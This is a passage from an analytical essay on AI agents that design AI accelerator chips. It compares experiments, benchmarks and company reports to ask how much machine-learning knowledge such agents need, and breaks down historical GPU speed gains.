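The first network needs multipliers and the second needs memory, and the surrogate could learn this from other networks with similar numbers. PRIME's chips were on average 1.26 times as fast as those from an evolutionary search that was free to simulate the new applications. The gain was again uneven, with the two methods about equal in two of the four trials. In the other two, which both combined U-Net with the speech decoder, PRIME's chips were 1.5 and 1.7 times as fast. Reusing old designs directly would have achieved much of that gain. When the researchers took the best designs that evolutionary search had found for the other networks and tested them on U-Net and the speech decoder, PRIME's lead shrank to 7–10%.

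PRIME's inputs were ten numbers per chip and a handful per application, a minimal description of the workload that didn't explain what a neural network is. But its surrogate model is itself a neural network, with two transformer layers. A designer barred from machine learning could hardly have invented PRIME, though they could have written an evolutionary search that came within a few per cent of PRIME's results on most of the networks.

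### Hiding the names of the parts

PRIME can't show how much knowledge helps a designer, because it started with none. *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo, 2026) describes an experiment that hid the meaning of the problem from an AI agent with plenty of knowledge. The researchers, at Microsoft, gave the agent the same search under two conditions. In one, it saw named hardware parameters, such as the number of cores and the size of each cache. In the other, it saw fifteen anonymous variables, x₀ to x₁₄, each between 0 and 1, and a prompt that presented the job as a mathematical optimisation problem. The simulator, the permitted designs and the feedback figures were the same in both, except that the figures had no informative labels in the anonymous condition.

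The agent started from a version of NVIDIA's A100 GPU modelled on a newer manufacturing process. Smaller circuits left 186 of about 701 square millimetres free for more cores, cache or on-chip bandwidth. The agent couldn't change the off-chip memory bandwidth. For the workload, the researchers picked nine matrix products in 16-bit floating point from 154 recorded on an H200, a later NVIDIA GPU. The nine products' operational intensities ranged from 1 to 908 operations per byte, so some needed memory bandwidth and others needed multipliers.

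For each candidate chip, the evaluator searched for the best tile sizes and loop orders, so the agent never had to work out how to run a matrix product on the chip it proposed. The agent wrote and revised its own search program over 12 turns, with up to 300 simulator calls per turn.

In two further conditions, a second agent acted as a critic. After each turn it reviewed the results so far and recommended where to look next, but it couldn't run simulations or submit designs. Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The full results are:

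| Condition | Runs | Average of each run's best design (µs) | Best design in any run (µs) | Simulator calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts, no critic | 6 | 718.9 | 709.9 | 58 |
| Named parts, critic | 6 | 744.2 | 713.8 | 128 |
| Anonymous variables, critic | 6 | 781.0 | 719.3 | 151 |
| Anonymous variables, no critic | 5 | 819.9 | 750.1 | 194 |

For comparison, the modelled A100 took 910.3 microseconds and the modelled H200 took 750.1.

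Without a critic, the agent that saw the names found designs with 12.3% lower latency on average and needed 70% fewer simulator calls. The anonymous agent still improved on the A100 by about 10%, roughly half the other agent's improvement.

The transcripts suggest how the names helped. Early in one run, the agent worked out that some of the products were limited by memory and others by multipliers, and it divided the spare area between the two. Its biggest gain came from reading the cost model and noticing that the chip's area didn't depend on the shape of the matrix unit's tiles, so larger tiles added no area. It also made mistakes. It once cut the caches to make room for more cores, found that this slowed down an important product, and reversed the decision on the next turn. The anonymous agent's notes contain only coordinates, scores and estimates of noise.

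Sharan and colleagues conclude that architectural knowledge and criticism are partial substitutes, because a critic helped the anonymous agent but not the agent with named parts. They write that the critic recovered most of the gap, which is true only of the best designs, where the two conditions with a critic differ by 0.8%. The gap between the averages fell from 101 microseconds to 37, but the critic improved the anonymous agent's average by only 39. The rest of the reduction came from the agent with named parts doing worse when it had a critic. The averages are the better guide because, with five or six runs per condition, the best design in any run depends heavily on luck.

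The researchers describe their findings as preliminary and list several other reasons for caution. Each agent decided for itself how many simulations to run, so the difference in simulator calls isn't a controlled result. The space contains broad plateaus where many different designs score almost equally well, so it is easy to succeed without understanding anything. They modelled only one accelerator. The designs that beat the H200 did so on nine matrix products, while the real H200 also has to run other workloads.

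Part of the 12.3% could come from access to the evaluator's source code rather than from the names. The agent with named parts read the code, and once used it to reject its critic's advice to raise the off-chip bandwidth. The agent in the anonymous condition could not see how its variables were translated into hardware, so it may not have had the same access.

The hidden knowledge was mostly about hardware. The named version described the job as accelerator design, and one product's label hinted that it came from text generation. But the agent used that product only as an example of something limited by memory bandwidth, which anyone can calculate from its array sizes. The anonymous agent couldn't apply what it knew about either hardware or neural networks. So in this space, the two kinds of knowledge together improved latency by about 12%, and knowledge of machine learning can account for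 only part of that. However, every design had to use 16-bit numbers, which excluded the choices for which knowledge of machine learning matters most.

### Agents that read the evaluator's reports

Other recent searches also use language models, but to get more information from each simulation. *Beacon* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) designs accelerators made of several small chips, called chiplets, which can each have different amounts of memory and arithmetic hardware. A full evaluation of such a design typically takes tens of minutes. Bayesian optimisation uses only the final score, whereas *Beacon*'s agents also read the simulator's reports on timing, memory traffic and idle circuits.

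One example of the difference is a search through 324 designs for two steps of attention, with one step on each chiplet. Early on, Bayesian optimisation tried a large number of multipliers on the first chiplet with a buffer too small to supply them. The design scored terribly, and the score didn't show which of the two choices was responsible. The program avoided large numbers of multipliers until about the 67th evaluation, when it tried them with a bigger buffer, and it found the best design at the 86th. A language model that read the reports found it at the fifth. Trying the designs in random order would take 162 evaluations on average.

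The researchers chose this single example to make their point. In their wider tests, with equal numbers of evaluations, the agents' designs scored 25.1% to 93.5% better than those from random search, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning on a combined measure of latency, energy and cost. It is possible to see that a buffer is too small without knowing what attention is for. But the model could see the names of the operations, so its knowledge of transformers may have helped.

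In *ArchAgent*, Emani and Manjusha (2026) apply a similar method to whole computing centres. For a mixture of AI and scientific programs, their agent divides a one-megawatt power budget among existing chips rather than designing new ones. With 100 evaluations, its best system scored 1.93 times as high as a centre full of H100 GPUs, compared with 1.65 for hill climbing and 1.51 for random search. The agent passed hill climbing's final score after 18 evaluations.

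Those three scores come from one run each. With 50 evaluations, the agent averaged 1.71 over two runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so its lead over hill climbing's 1.61 could easily be chance. Part of the gain over the H100 centre comes from newer chips. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice between an agent and hill climbing. With a weaker model, the agent averaged 0.87, worse than the H100 centre and far worse than random search.

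### Taking the simulator away

In all of these experiments, the search program could test its designs. Wang and colleagues measured how much agents depend on such testing with ArchEval, a benchmark of AI agents as chip architects. It contains 20 challenges, from processor caches to AI accelerators, each with three levels of support. At the first level, the agent gets a prepared set-up and can submit designs repeatedly to see their scores. At the second, it gets the simulator's source code and must set up its own experiments. At the third, it gets only a description of the task and evidence about the workload, and must submit a design without simulating anything.

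The table gives each agent's average score relative to a reference design, where 1 means equally good, and the share of challenges in which it beat the reference:

| Agent's model | Repeated feedback | Simulator source code | No simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.74 (85%) | 1.88 (95%) | 1.21 (65%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.68 (85%) | 1.90 (85%) | 0.61 (25%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.75 (85%) | 1.32 (60%) | 0.72 (35%) |
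| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 (60%) | 0.73 (35%) | 0.45 (30%) |

Without a simulator, three of the four agents did worse than the reference on average. They could usually produce a working design but couldn't tell whether it was good. Of the 80 designs submitted at this level, 56 worked and met the constraints, and 31 of those were worse than the reference. In 19 cases the agent had predicted an improvement.

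The results for AI chips are more encouraging than the overall averages. Four of the challenges concern accelerators for neural networks. In three of them, the agent divides the layers of an image transformer among four systolic arrays, and in the fourth it chooses tiles and loop orders for ResNet-50. Even without a simulator, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.69 on these four, Gemini 3.5 Flash 1.65 and Gemma 1.58. Only Flash-Lite fell below the reference, at 0.75. The overall averages are low largely because of challenges about communication between chips, where three of the agents chose the same method for every traffic pattern and some of their scores were below 0.1.

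The accelerator challenges don't test chip design, though, because the chip is fixed and the agent only decides how to use it. Intuition was also unreliable for the largest arrays, where all four agents did worse than the reference. In one of the systolic-array challenges, GPT-5.5 used all four cores and scored 0.80. When it had the simulator's source code, it ran experiments, found that a single core was faster, and scored 1.58.

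The challenge to design a network together with its accelerator does involve machine learning directly, because the network has to classify at least 73.8% of a set of images correctly. Without a simulator, GPT-5.5 scored 2.62 and Gemma 1.80, while the two Gemini agents produced no valid design. Their failure doesn't show that they lacked knowledge of machine learning, because they also failed a similar challenge that involved designing only the hardware.

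Wang and colleagues ran each agent once per challenge and level, and GPT-5.5 used different supporting software from the others, so small differences between agents mean little. The large drop without feedback is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that much of current agents' success depends on an evaluator that people built.

### What people decide before the search starts

The search programs chose quantities and combinations, but people had already made the decisions that turned each candidate into an AI system:

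| Search | People decided | The search program decided |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | a grid that multiplies matrices, the networks, the simulator | ten quantities |
| Sharan and colleagues | 16-bit matrix units, nine matrix products and their importance, the simulator | fifteen quantities and options |
| Li and colleagues | the kinds of chiplet, the model to run, the simulator | the number of chiplets and the settings of each |
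| Emani and Manjusha | a catalogue of existing chips, the mixture of programs, the cost model | which chips to buy and what to use them for |

Every candidate in Sharan and colleagues' search space is an AI accelerator. The smallest matrix unit they allow does 64 multiply-and-adds per cycle, and no setting removes the unit. Searching this space therefore can't show whether designing the space required knowledge of machine learning.

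But not everything in the table is machine learning knowledge. Kung and Leiserson designed grids for multiplying matrices in the 1970s without knowing any machine learning. Recording 154 matrix products requires access to a running model, but no understanding of it. An engineer with that recording and a computer architecture textbook could have written most of Sharan and colleagues' search space.

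The number format is the exception. If it had been a sixteenth parameter and designs were still scored only on latency, any competent search would have picked the narrowest format available, because narrower numbers are faster and latency doesn't reflect whether the networks still work. To prevent this, someone who understands the application has to add an accuracy test to the evaluator.

PRIME illustrates Wang and colleagues' point that a narrow search wouldn't produce quantisation or sparsity. None of the ten parameters in its main template reduces the number of bits or removes weights, so it couldn't have discovered either technique. If someone adds "bits per weight" to the parameters and an accuracy test to the evaluator, a simple search can find a good setting, but that person has already thought of quantisation.

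The same is true of Emani and Manjusha's third example, disaggregated serving, which uses separate hardware for reading prompts and for writing answers. They say that an agent can propose this independently. But their design format labels each group of chips with a role, and the available labels include "prefill" (reading prompts) and "decode" (writing answers). Hill climbing could find the same arrangement by changing labels at random.

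An agent that writes code could in principle go beyond the search space it is given. ArchEval included six challenges in which agents had to write a new mechanism in code rather than list settings. Of the 72 submissions, only one contained a mechanism that didn't just combine a few known ones, and it did 9% worse than a standard method. Another language model judged which submissions were new, and the challenges were about ordinary processors, not AI chips. So agents seldom invent mechanisms even when no knowledge is withheld from them. If an agent without machine learning knowledge failed to invent quantisation, that lack of knowledge might not be the reason.

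### An experiment that would answer the question

None of these experiments used a designer with knowledge of hardware but not of machine learning. PRIME and Bayesian optimisation had no knowledge of either, while the language models in the other experiments had knowledge of both. Sharan and colleagues hid the meaning of the parts, and Wang and colleagues removed the feedback, but neither group removed the model's knowledge of neural networks.

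A direct test would need two language models with the same size and training, except that one had never read about machine learning. It would still have to read about computer architecture, numerical analysis and signal processing, since otherwise the experiment would measure the loss of those subjects too. Test questions could confirm that the models were equal in everything except machine learning. Both would then design chips for the same workload under several conditions:

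- **Fixed number formats.** The models receive array sizes, time limits and a simulator. If the workload description is enough, they should do equally well.
- **Free number formats and a stated tolerance.** They also receive a limit on numerical error for each operation. This tests whether a bare number can replace an understanding of why networks tolerate rounding.
- **Free number formats and an accuracy test.** They can run the test only a limited number of times, so a model that can guess which layers are sensitive has an advantage.
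- **No template.** They can add new circuits and change the operations themselves, which would show whether the ignorant model ever thinks of removing weights or sharing keys and values.
- **Later workloads.** The researchers score the finished chips on networks that appeared after both models' training, to measure what knowledge of the field adds to a forecast.

A simpler version would use an ordinary model and disguise the workload, for instance as an airflow simulation. Sharan and colleagues' method could easily do this by keeping the names of the hardware parts and hiding only the purpose of the arithmetic. But a model that knows about transformers would probably recognise a softmax between two matrix products despite the disguise.

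Either version would need far more runs than the existing experiments. In Emani and Manjusha's tests with 50 evaluations, the standard deviation was about 9% of the average score. If designs in the new experiment varied as much, the researchers would need roughly 55 runs per model in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference. That estimate is uncertain because the standard deviation comes from only two runs.

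## What do today's chip-design agents have to be told?

Without such an experiment, the best evidence is the instructions that engineers have given to working chip-design agents. If the instructions included a fact, the agent didn't have to know it already. Some agents get a finished circuit and have to make it smaller, while others get a research paper and have to turn it into a chip.

*RoofLang* (2026) presents a language for describing systems that run language models. It lists three things an agent needs to design such systems on its own: a general description of the workload, a way to check that each change is valid, and an evaluator. The list doesn't include an understanding of machine learning, although people may need that understanding to supply the three items.

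### Shrinking a circuit without changing its behaviour

The task that needs the least explanation is to make an existing circuit smaller or faster. Suppose a circuit adds either b or c to a, depending on a control signal s:

```
before:  if s then (a + b) else (a + c)     two adders
after:   a + (if s then b else c)           one adder
```

Both versions give the same answer for every input, so this is a result-preserving change. An engineer can confirm that with an equivalence checker, a program that connects both circuits to the same inputs and searches for a case where their outputs differ. If a, b and c are 8-bit numbers, there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible inputs, but the checker needs to consider only two cases, because both versions compute a + b when s is 1 and a + c when s is 0.

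Such proofs are more valuable for larger circuits. A circuit with two 32-bit inputs has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible input combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. Checkers therefore translate the circuits into logical formulas and look for a contradiction. Multipliers are hard even for this method, and engineers often have to break the proof into steps.

An agent can improve a multiplier without knowing what the numbers mean if it has the old circuit, a checker, and a tool that estimates area and delay.

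OpenAI used its models for this kind of work on Jalapeño, its first inference chip. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that the models' proposals had reduced the area of the logic cells by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. In the vector unit, the models found operations that could share hardware, as in the example above, and ways to store fewer intermediate results. In the matrix unit, one redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A cycle-by-cycle checker would reject this multiplier because its answer arrives a cycle early. Engineers have to adjust the checker for the new timing and make sure the neighbouring circuits can handle it.

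OpenAI also reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance or area on blocks of AMD's flagship GPU, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. The model rewrote the RTL and used Synopsys's chip-design tools to check that each block behaved as before. OpenAI doesn't say whether the tools proved this or only tested it. AMD has included some of the changes in a design sent for manufacturing, which suggests that its engineers trusted the checks.

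These are mostly the companies' own figures, and they don't all match. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* lists the numbers OpenAI presented at the Hot Chips conference in August, including an 8% saving for the SIMD units. OpenAI later gave 13% for what appear to be the same circuits, which may include further work or use a different baseline. At the conference, OpenAI also reported a 56% improvement to one 16-bit multiplier, but only a 10% saving in area for the whole matrix unit, which contains many other circuits. As a share of the whole chip, the saving is smaller still. If the matrix unit took up a quarter of a chip, shrinking it by 10% would free 2.5% of the chip's area.

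*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) surveys this field and includes an earlier example from Google DeepMind. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best, removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit for a TPU. Arithmetic alone can show that a bit is unnecessary. For example, a sum of 256 products of signed 8-bit integers always fits in 24 bits, so an engineer can replace a 32-bit adder with a 24-bit one without changing any result. The saving in the TPU was modest, since ordinary synthesis software independently found the same simplification.

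### What the agent may leave out

OpenAI tested its models more systematically on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. The models had to make each processor run more instructions per second on programs they couldn't see. A design scored zero if it failed a correctness check or grew to more than 16 times the original area. In a second version, the models got written requirements and had to design the processor themselves.

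All five models scored higher when they started from the requirements. OpenAI suggests this is partly because the models could omit features of the original processors, such as performance counters and some instructions, that did little for speed on the test programs. So an agent doesn't need to know much about a workload to make a processor faster, but its instructions and tests have to cover everything the customer wants to keep.

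People decided what to keep in the design of Jalapeño, OpenAI's inference chip. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company designed the chip, its memory and its network around real language-model workloads. Software can keep the KV cache close to the circuits that use it, and the same design handles both reading prompts and writing answers. AI helped explore implementations, but Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI hasn't claimed AI invented the architecture.

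OpenAI reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as comparable NVIDIA systems at peak throughput. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) write in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that OpenAI invited their firm, SemiAnalysis, to its labs to see and benchmark the chip. That gives outsiders some reason to trust claims about the chip, but benchmarking the finished product can't show how much the models contributed to the design and how much the human architects did.

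### Four designs by one agent

Verkor, a chip-design start-up, has published the instructions for four designs, so they can be compared. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent system that runs on language models released in April 2026. Its predecessor built a simple processor in about 12 hours from a very precise specification. The new version can write its own specification.

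The table summarises what Verkor supplied for each design. The hours are calculated from the relative running times that Krishna and colleagues give.

| Design | Main instructions | Reference for checking | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption core | inputs and outputs, the AES standard, maximum throughput | existing encryption software | 48 hours |
| Floating-point adder | number format, rounding rule, clock speed | NumPy, a numerical library | 9 hours |
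| Network reduction unit | packet layout, number formats, buffers, priorities | the existing switch and its tests, with additions | 4 hours |
| VerTQ attention accelerator | a research paper, position in the system, bits per number | a software version and data from a language model | 80 hours |

The encryption core and the adder needed no machine learning content. AES, a widely used encryption standard, fixes every bit of the output, so the agent could check its core against existing software. It produced a version for a 7-nanometre process that encrypts more than 400 gigabits per second. Krishna and colleagues point out that the agent used a very different circuit here than on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. But the user had told it to make that change, warning that lookup tables would be too slow in the new process and asking for deep pipelines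 instead.

For the adder, the user allowed the agent to treat denormals, numbers extremely close to zero, as exactly zero. This changes some results, and the agent needed only a few words of permission to do it. Checking the adder took more effort than designing it, and the agent compared 918,000 test cases with NumPy's answers. The finished adder ran at 896 megahertz on the FPGA, above the target of 800.

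The network reduction unit does have a machine learning purpose. When several chips train one model, each computes its own adjustments to the weights, and the chips then have to add them up. The agent modified a network switch to do this addition and send the total back to all the chips.

Verkor's instructions for this unit included nearly every design decision. They specified that the numbers would arrive in BF16 but that the switch should add them in 32 bits. This matters because between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even whole numbers. A switch that added 256, 1, 1 and 1 in BF16 would round away each 1 and get 256. With a 32-bit sum it would get 259, and if it then cut off the extra bits, as the instructions suggested, it would send out 258.

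The user mentioned in one sentence that the unit would add gradients in an AI cluster. An agent could have built it from the rest of the instructions without any knowledge of gradients. This was the quickest of the four projects, probably because the agent had few decisions left to make and an existing design to extend.

### The attention accelerator

VerTQ is the most informative of the four designs, because the agent received much less detail and the task was closer to machine learning. The user asked for hardware that would run TurboQuant, which compresses the KV cache by rotating and rounding it, and compute attention from the compressed cache. The agent got the paper, a software version and about a page of instructions. Over roughly 80 hours, it worked out an architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, laid the design out for an FPGA and connected a simulation of it to vLLM, a common program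 for serving language models.

People had still made the decisions that most affect the model's answers. They chose TurboQuant, 16-bit numbers for the uncompressed cache, and the number of bits for compressed keys. They also suggested placing the new block between the processor and memory and having it calculate the attention scores. Shen and colleagues list choosing the quantisation among the problems that language-model agents have barely been tried on, and VerTQ did not test agents on it either.

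The agent's own choices used several kinds of knowledge. The simplest to explain is how VerTQ avoids most of the multiplications in attention. TurboQuant builds each compressed key from a short list of values, so many of the numbers in a key are equal. Suppose a query is (2, 5, 1, 4) and the key is (0.7, −0.2, 0.7, −0.2). Multiplying them number by number takes four multiplications. It is cheaper to add the query numbers that share a key value first:

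0.7 × (2 + 1) − 0.2 × (5 + 4) = 0.3

This takes two multiplications and gives the same answer. With a list of eight values and keys of 128 numbers, it takes eight multiplications instead of 128, which would explain the 16-fold reduction that Krishna and colleagues report. Anyone who can read the formula might think of this, and the software version that Verkor supplied may already have used it.

The agent also decided where to use 16-bit arithmetic and where 32 bits were necessary. It kept the running sums of the softmax in 32 bits, which a numerical analyst would probably have done too, since small errors build up in long sums.

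The agent used information about language models most clearly when it designed its own arithmetic circuits. It tuned them to the ranges of numbers found in these models and built a special unit for the exponentials in softmax. Part of this specialization follows from the formula. FlashAttention subtracts the highest score so far from each score, so the input to the exponential is never positive and the output lies between 0 and 1. A softmax circuit can therefore omit the parts that handle large positive inputs.

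But the formula doesn't show how far below zero the inputs usually fall, and the agent optimised the unit for their actual distribution. It could have measured that distribution in its test data, which was captured from Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, or relied on what its underlying language model had learned in training. Krishna and colleagues don't say which. If the captured data was enough, an agent without machine learning knowledge could have designed the same unit.

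The first version of the unit approximated the exponential with a polynomial that was sometimes too inaccurate, so the agent replaced it with a fifth-degree one. For an input of −0.5, a third-degree Taylor polynomial is off by 0.4% and a fifth-degree one by 0.003%. Rounding the exact answer to a 16-bit floating-point number adds an error of up to 0.05%, so only the third-degree polynomial would noticeably reduce the accuracy of a 16-bit result.

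An equivalence checker couldn't have settled whether VerTQ was correct, because VerTQ's answers differ slightly from the reference software's by design. The agent had to trace every discrepancy to its cause and judge whether it was a bug or a reasonable trade of accuracy for efficiency. Most were reasonable trades, but this work took a lot of the project's time. Inputs of unusually large magnitude can still produce bigger discrepancies.

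The tests were also limited. The agent laid out VerTQ for an FPGA at 125 megahertz, but it ran the full 36-layer model only in simulation and with a context of 64 tokens, because Verkor had few simulation servers. At that length, Qwen3-4B's uncompressed KV cache takes up about 9 megabytes, compared with 8 gigabytes for the weights at 16 bits. The test could reveal mistakes in the circuits, but not whether VerTQ speeds up a model with a long text or whether small errors add up over thousands of tokens. Krishna and colleagues give an area of 5.7 square millimetres for a 16-nanometre chip, but this is an estimate.

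### A program as the only description

Verkor's engineers told their agent how many bits to use. *A3D* (Nallathambi, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has to work this out for itself, though for scientific programs rather than language models. Its agents get a program's source code, an example job for it to run, and general instructions for compiling and running it. They aren't given a list of operations or told which part to accelerate.

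The agents first run the program and measure which functions take the most time. They record the inputs and outputs of the slowest functions, rewrite these functions in a form that can be turned into hardware, and check the new versions against the recordings. One agent then reduces the number of bits in each variable by trial and error, as long as the program still works correctly. Finally, the system generates many versions of the circuit and keeps those with the best combinations of speed and area.

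Nallathambi and colleagues tried this on functions from two large programs that simulate molecules and electrons. One function prepares the inputs for a machine-learned model of the forces between atoms, and the agents took it through the same steps as the others. The agents produced at least seven worthwhile designs for each function without human help.

A designer who knew no machine learning might work on AI chips in a similar way, using the program and a test in place of an explanation of what the calculation is for. But the method hasn't yet produced an impressive chip. The fastest design for one function took 7.85 milliseconds per run in simulation, against 2.1 milliseconds on a small NVIDIA GPU. It drew less power than the GPU but took longer, so it used slightly more energy per run. These functions also access memory irregularly, which makes them harder to build circuits for than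 large matrix products.

### Redwood

In August 2026, the start-up Architect Labs announced Redwood, an accelerator for robots, drones and similar devices. According to the abstract of *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote a high-level specification, and the company's AI system took under two weeks to produce everything below it, including the RTL, tests, formal proofs and low-level software. When the architects changed the specification, the system had a new version running on an FPGA in less than 48 hours.

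The headline claim is that Redwood gives 3.4 times as much performance per watt as NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. But Architect Labs has not yet manufactured the chip. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, explains that the company measured its design on an FPGA and used the results to model a chip made with Samsung's 8-nanometre process. The Russian-language article *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* ("AI designed a chip for AI by itself") gives figures for Qwen3 0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights:

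| | Redwood on an FPGA, measured | Jetson Orin Nano, measured | Redwood at 8 nm, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 250 MHz | 1,020 MHz | not given |
| Tokens per second | 12.1 | 28 | 49 |
| Power | not given | 2.59 W | 1.335 W |

In the only direct comparison, Redwood was less than half as fast as the NVIDIA product. This is partly because FPGAs run at low clock speeds, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the design. The projection assumes that a manufactured chip would be four times as fast as the FPGA. A clock speed of about 1,000 megahertz would achieve that if nothing else limited the chip, but the speed of generating text for a single user depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which doesn't rise automatically with clock speed.

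Architect Labs reports that every block reached 95% coverage, meaning that its tests exercised 95% of the code and of the behaviours on a list. Tests can reach that coverage without checking for the right answer. The company also reports that the first version to go from simulation to the FPGA had no errors, which is more persuasive, though still self-reported.

How much of the system's work required machine learning knowledge depends on what the architects specified. Little of it did if they chose the number formats, the memory sizes and the types of model that Redwood should run, but a lot did if they wrote only a power limit and a list of models. Either could be called a "high-level specification".

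The company gave its agents more freedom in a later project, a general-purpose processor called Frostbite. Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* reports that people chose the test programs and success criteria, while the agents read research papers, compared architectures and developed the instruction set. The agents' first design document was 141 pages long. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that the company deleted it after the agents had written the first RTL, because many of its estimates were physically impossible. This fits ArchEval's finding that agents often can't tell whether a design is good until they can test it.

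In simulation, four of Frostbite's processing units did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional processor core of similar size. On the 15 programs not used for tuning, they did 3.83 times as much. One of those 15, a two-dimensional convolution (the main operation in CNNs), had the best result overall, at 23 times. But an AI accelerator would be much harder to beat at convolution than the simple general-purpose core used in this comparison.

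### Knowledge the agents already had

A short set of instructions can mean that a task needs little knowledge or that the agent already has it. The instructions for VerTQ mention attention, autoregressive decoding and the KV cache without explaining them, because the underlying language models had been trained on text about all three.

Earlier models needed more help. *GPT4AIGChip* (2023) describes a system that had to give its language model a library of worked examples, because models at the time had little knowledge of AI accelerators. People also had to assemble the generated parts and correct the connections between them. Much of this knowledge has since moved from the instructions into the models, and companies are adding more. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA trains internal models on its own RTL and documentation. Cognichip, another start-up, has trained models on more than ten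 million chip-design examples, its product chief says in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. Even so, one of Cognichip's customers gave the system a 55-page specification.

Krishna and colleagues dismiss as specious the objection that the models behind their earlier processor may have seen similar open-source designs during training. They add that no TurboQuant hardware was available online for their agent to copy when it designed VerTQ. That makes simple copying unlikely, but FlashAttention, softmax circuits and earlier accelerators were all public, so we can't tell from VerTQ's success what an agent that had read nothing about them could do.

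An agent that knew nothing about language models would need longer instructions, though perhaps not much longer. The reference software for VerTQ already contains the attention formula and the order of operations, and recordings from Qwen3-4B would show the range of the numbers. Discrepancies would be harder to handle, because the agent could trace a small difference to a rounded exponential but couldn't decide whether it was acceptable unless someone gave it a numerical limit or let it run the whole model and score the answers.

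## How much do improvements made without machine learning knowledge help AI?

A designer who knows nothing about machine learning could still help AI by improving what all chips share, such as transistors, memory and the links between chips. Dally's breakdown of how NVIDIA's GPUs became faster gives some idea of how much these improvements help.

### Dally's five factors

The 2023 version covered a 1,000-fold gain over ten years. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), slides for a National Academies workshop in November 2024, extended it to about 5,000-fold over 12 years. The K20X, a GPU from 2012, has a peak speed of 3.94 trillion operations per second, and the B200, from 2024, reaches 20,000 trillion. Dally gave the same five factors again in a lecture in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

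| Source of the gain | Factor | What the designers had to know about the workload | Share of the gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better manufacturing process | 3 | nothing | 13% |
| Twice as much silicon | 2 | nothing | 8% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | that the programs multiply matrices | 30% |
| Number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | how much error the application tolerates | 41% |
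| Sparsity | 2 | how much error the application tolerates | 8% |

The factors, which come from Dally, multiply to 4,800. He doesn't sort them by what a designer had to know, so the third column is debatable.

The shares use a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. A threefold gain adds 8 trillion operations per second if it comes first and 13,000 trillion if it comes last, so shares based on operations added would depend on the order of the gains. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold gain counts the same wherever it comes in the order.

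Under this sorting, a designer who knew nothing about the workload would have made chips 6 times as fast in 12 years, or 16% faster each year. A designer with a description of the workload would have made them 75 times as fast, or 43% faster each year. The remaining factor of 64, about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, required knowing that neural networks tolerate rounding and missing weights.

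### Problems with the breakdown

These are a vendor's figures for peak arithmetic, and some of them aren't quite consistent. The 20,000 trillion figure includes multiplications that the chip skips in sparse mode. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity, which is about 2,300 times the K20X's speed. For a company that doesn't use sparse mode, sparsity adds nothing to the gain, and number formats account for 45% of it.

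Dally's slides also put the improvement in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold. A chip that is 5,000 times as fast and 1,250 times as efficient draws four times as much power. Doubling the silicon could account for one doubling of the power, but nothing in the list accounts for the other, so one of the other factors must be too high. If the factor for number formats is too high, the share that depends on error tolerance falls from 49% to 41%. Supplying a chip with more power requires better cooling and wiring, but no knowledge of the workload.

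Dally's factor for number formats is rough. The square rule for multipliers would give a factor of 64 for going from 32 bits to 4, but he counts 32.

Some of this factor may also not have required knowledge of neural networks. Graphics programmers were using 16-bit floating-point numbers for colours in the early 2000s, so a designer who had never heard of deep learning might have added fast 16-bit arithmetic anyway. If the step from 32 to 16 bits gave a factor of four, the share that depends on error tolerance drops to 33%. However, this gives such a designer a lot of credit, since the K20X had no fast 16-bit arithmetic, and Dally says NVIDIA added it around 2015, when people were using it to train neural networks.

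Delivered speed can also differ a lot from peak speed. When the H100 came out, NVIDIA's engineers had about a week to prepare it for MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Six months later, after more work on the software, the same hardware was 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a gain that none of the five factors includes.

### How much faster ordinary arithmetic became

The sixfold figure for general improvements can be checked against calculations that use neither low precision nor matrix instructions. The table compares the two GPUs at either end of Dally's chart, using NVIDIA's data sheets for the rows that his slides don't cover:

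| | K20X (2012) | B200 (2024) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest arithmetic for AI (trillion operations/s) | 3.94 | 20,000 | 5,000× |
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 3.94 | about 80 | 20× |
| 64-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 1.31 | about 40 | 30× |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.25 | 8 | 32× |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 6 | 192 | 32× |

So the speed of ordinary arithmetic rose 20- to 30-fold, well above six. In a much larger sample, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that peak 32-bit speed doubled about every 2.3 years, both in 47 chips that machine learning researchers commonly used and in 1,948 GPUs of all kinds. That is a similar increase, 37-fold over 12 years.

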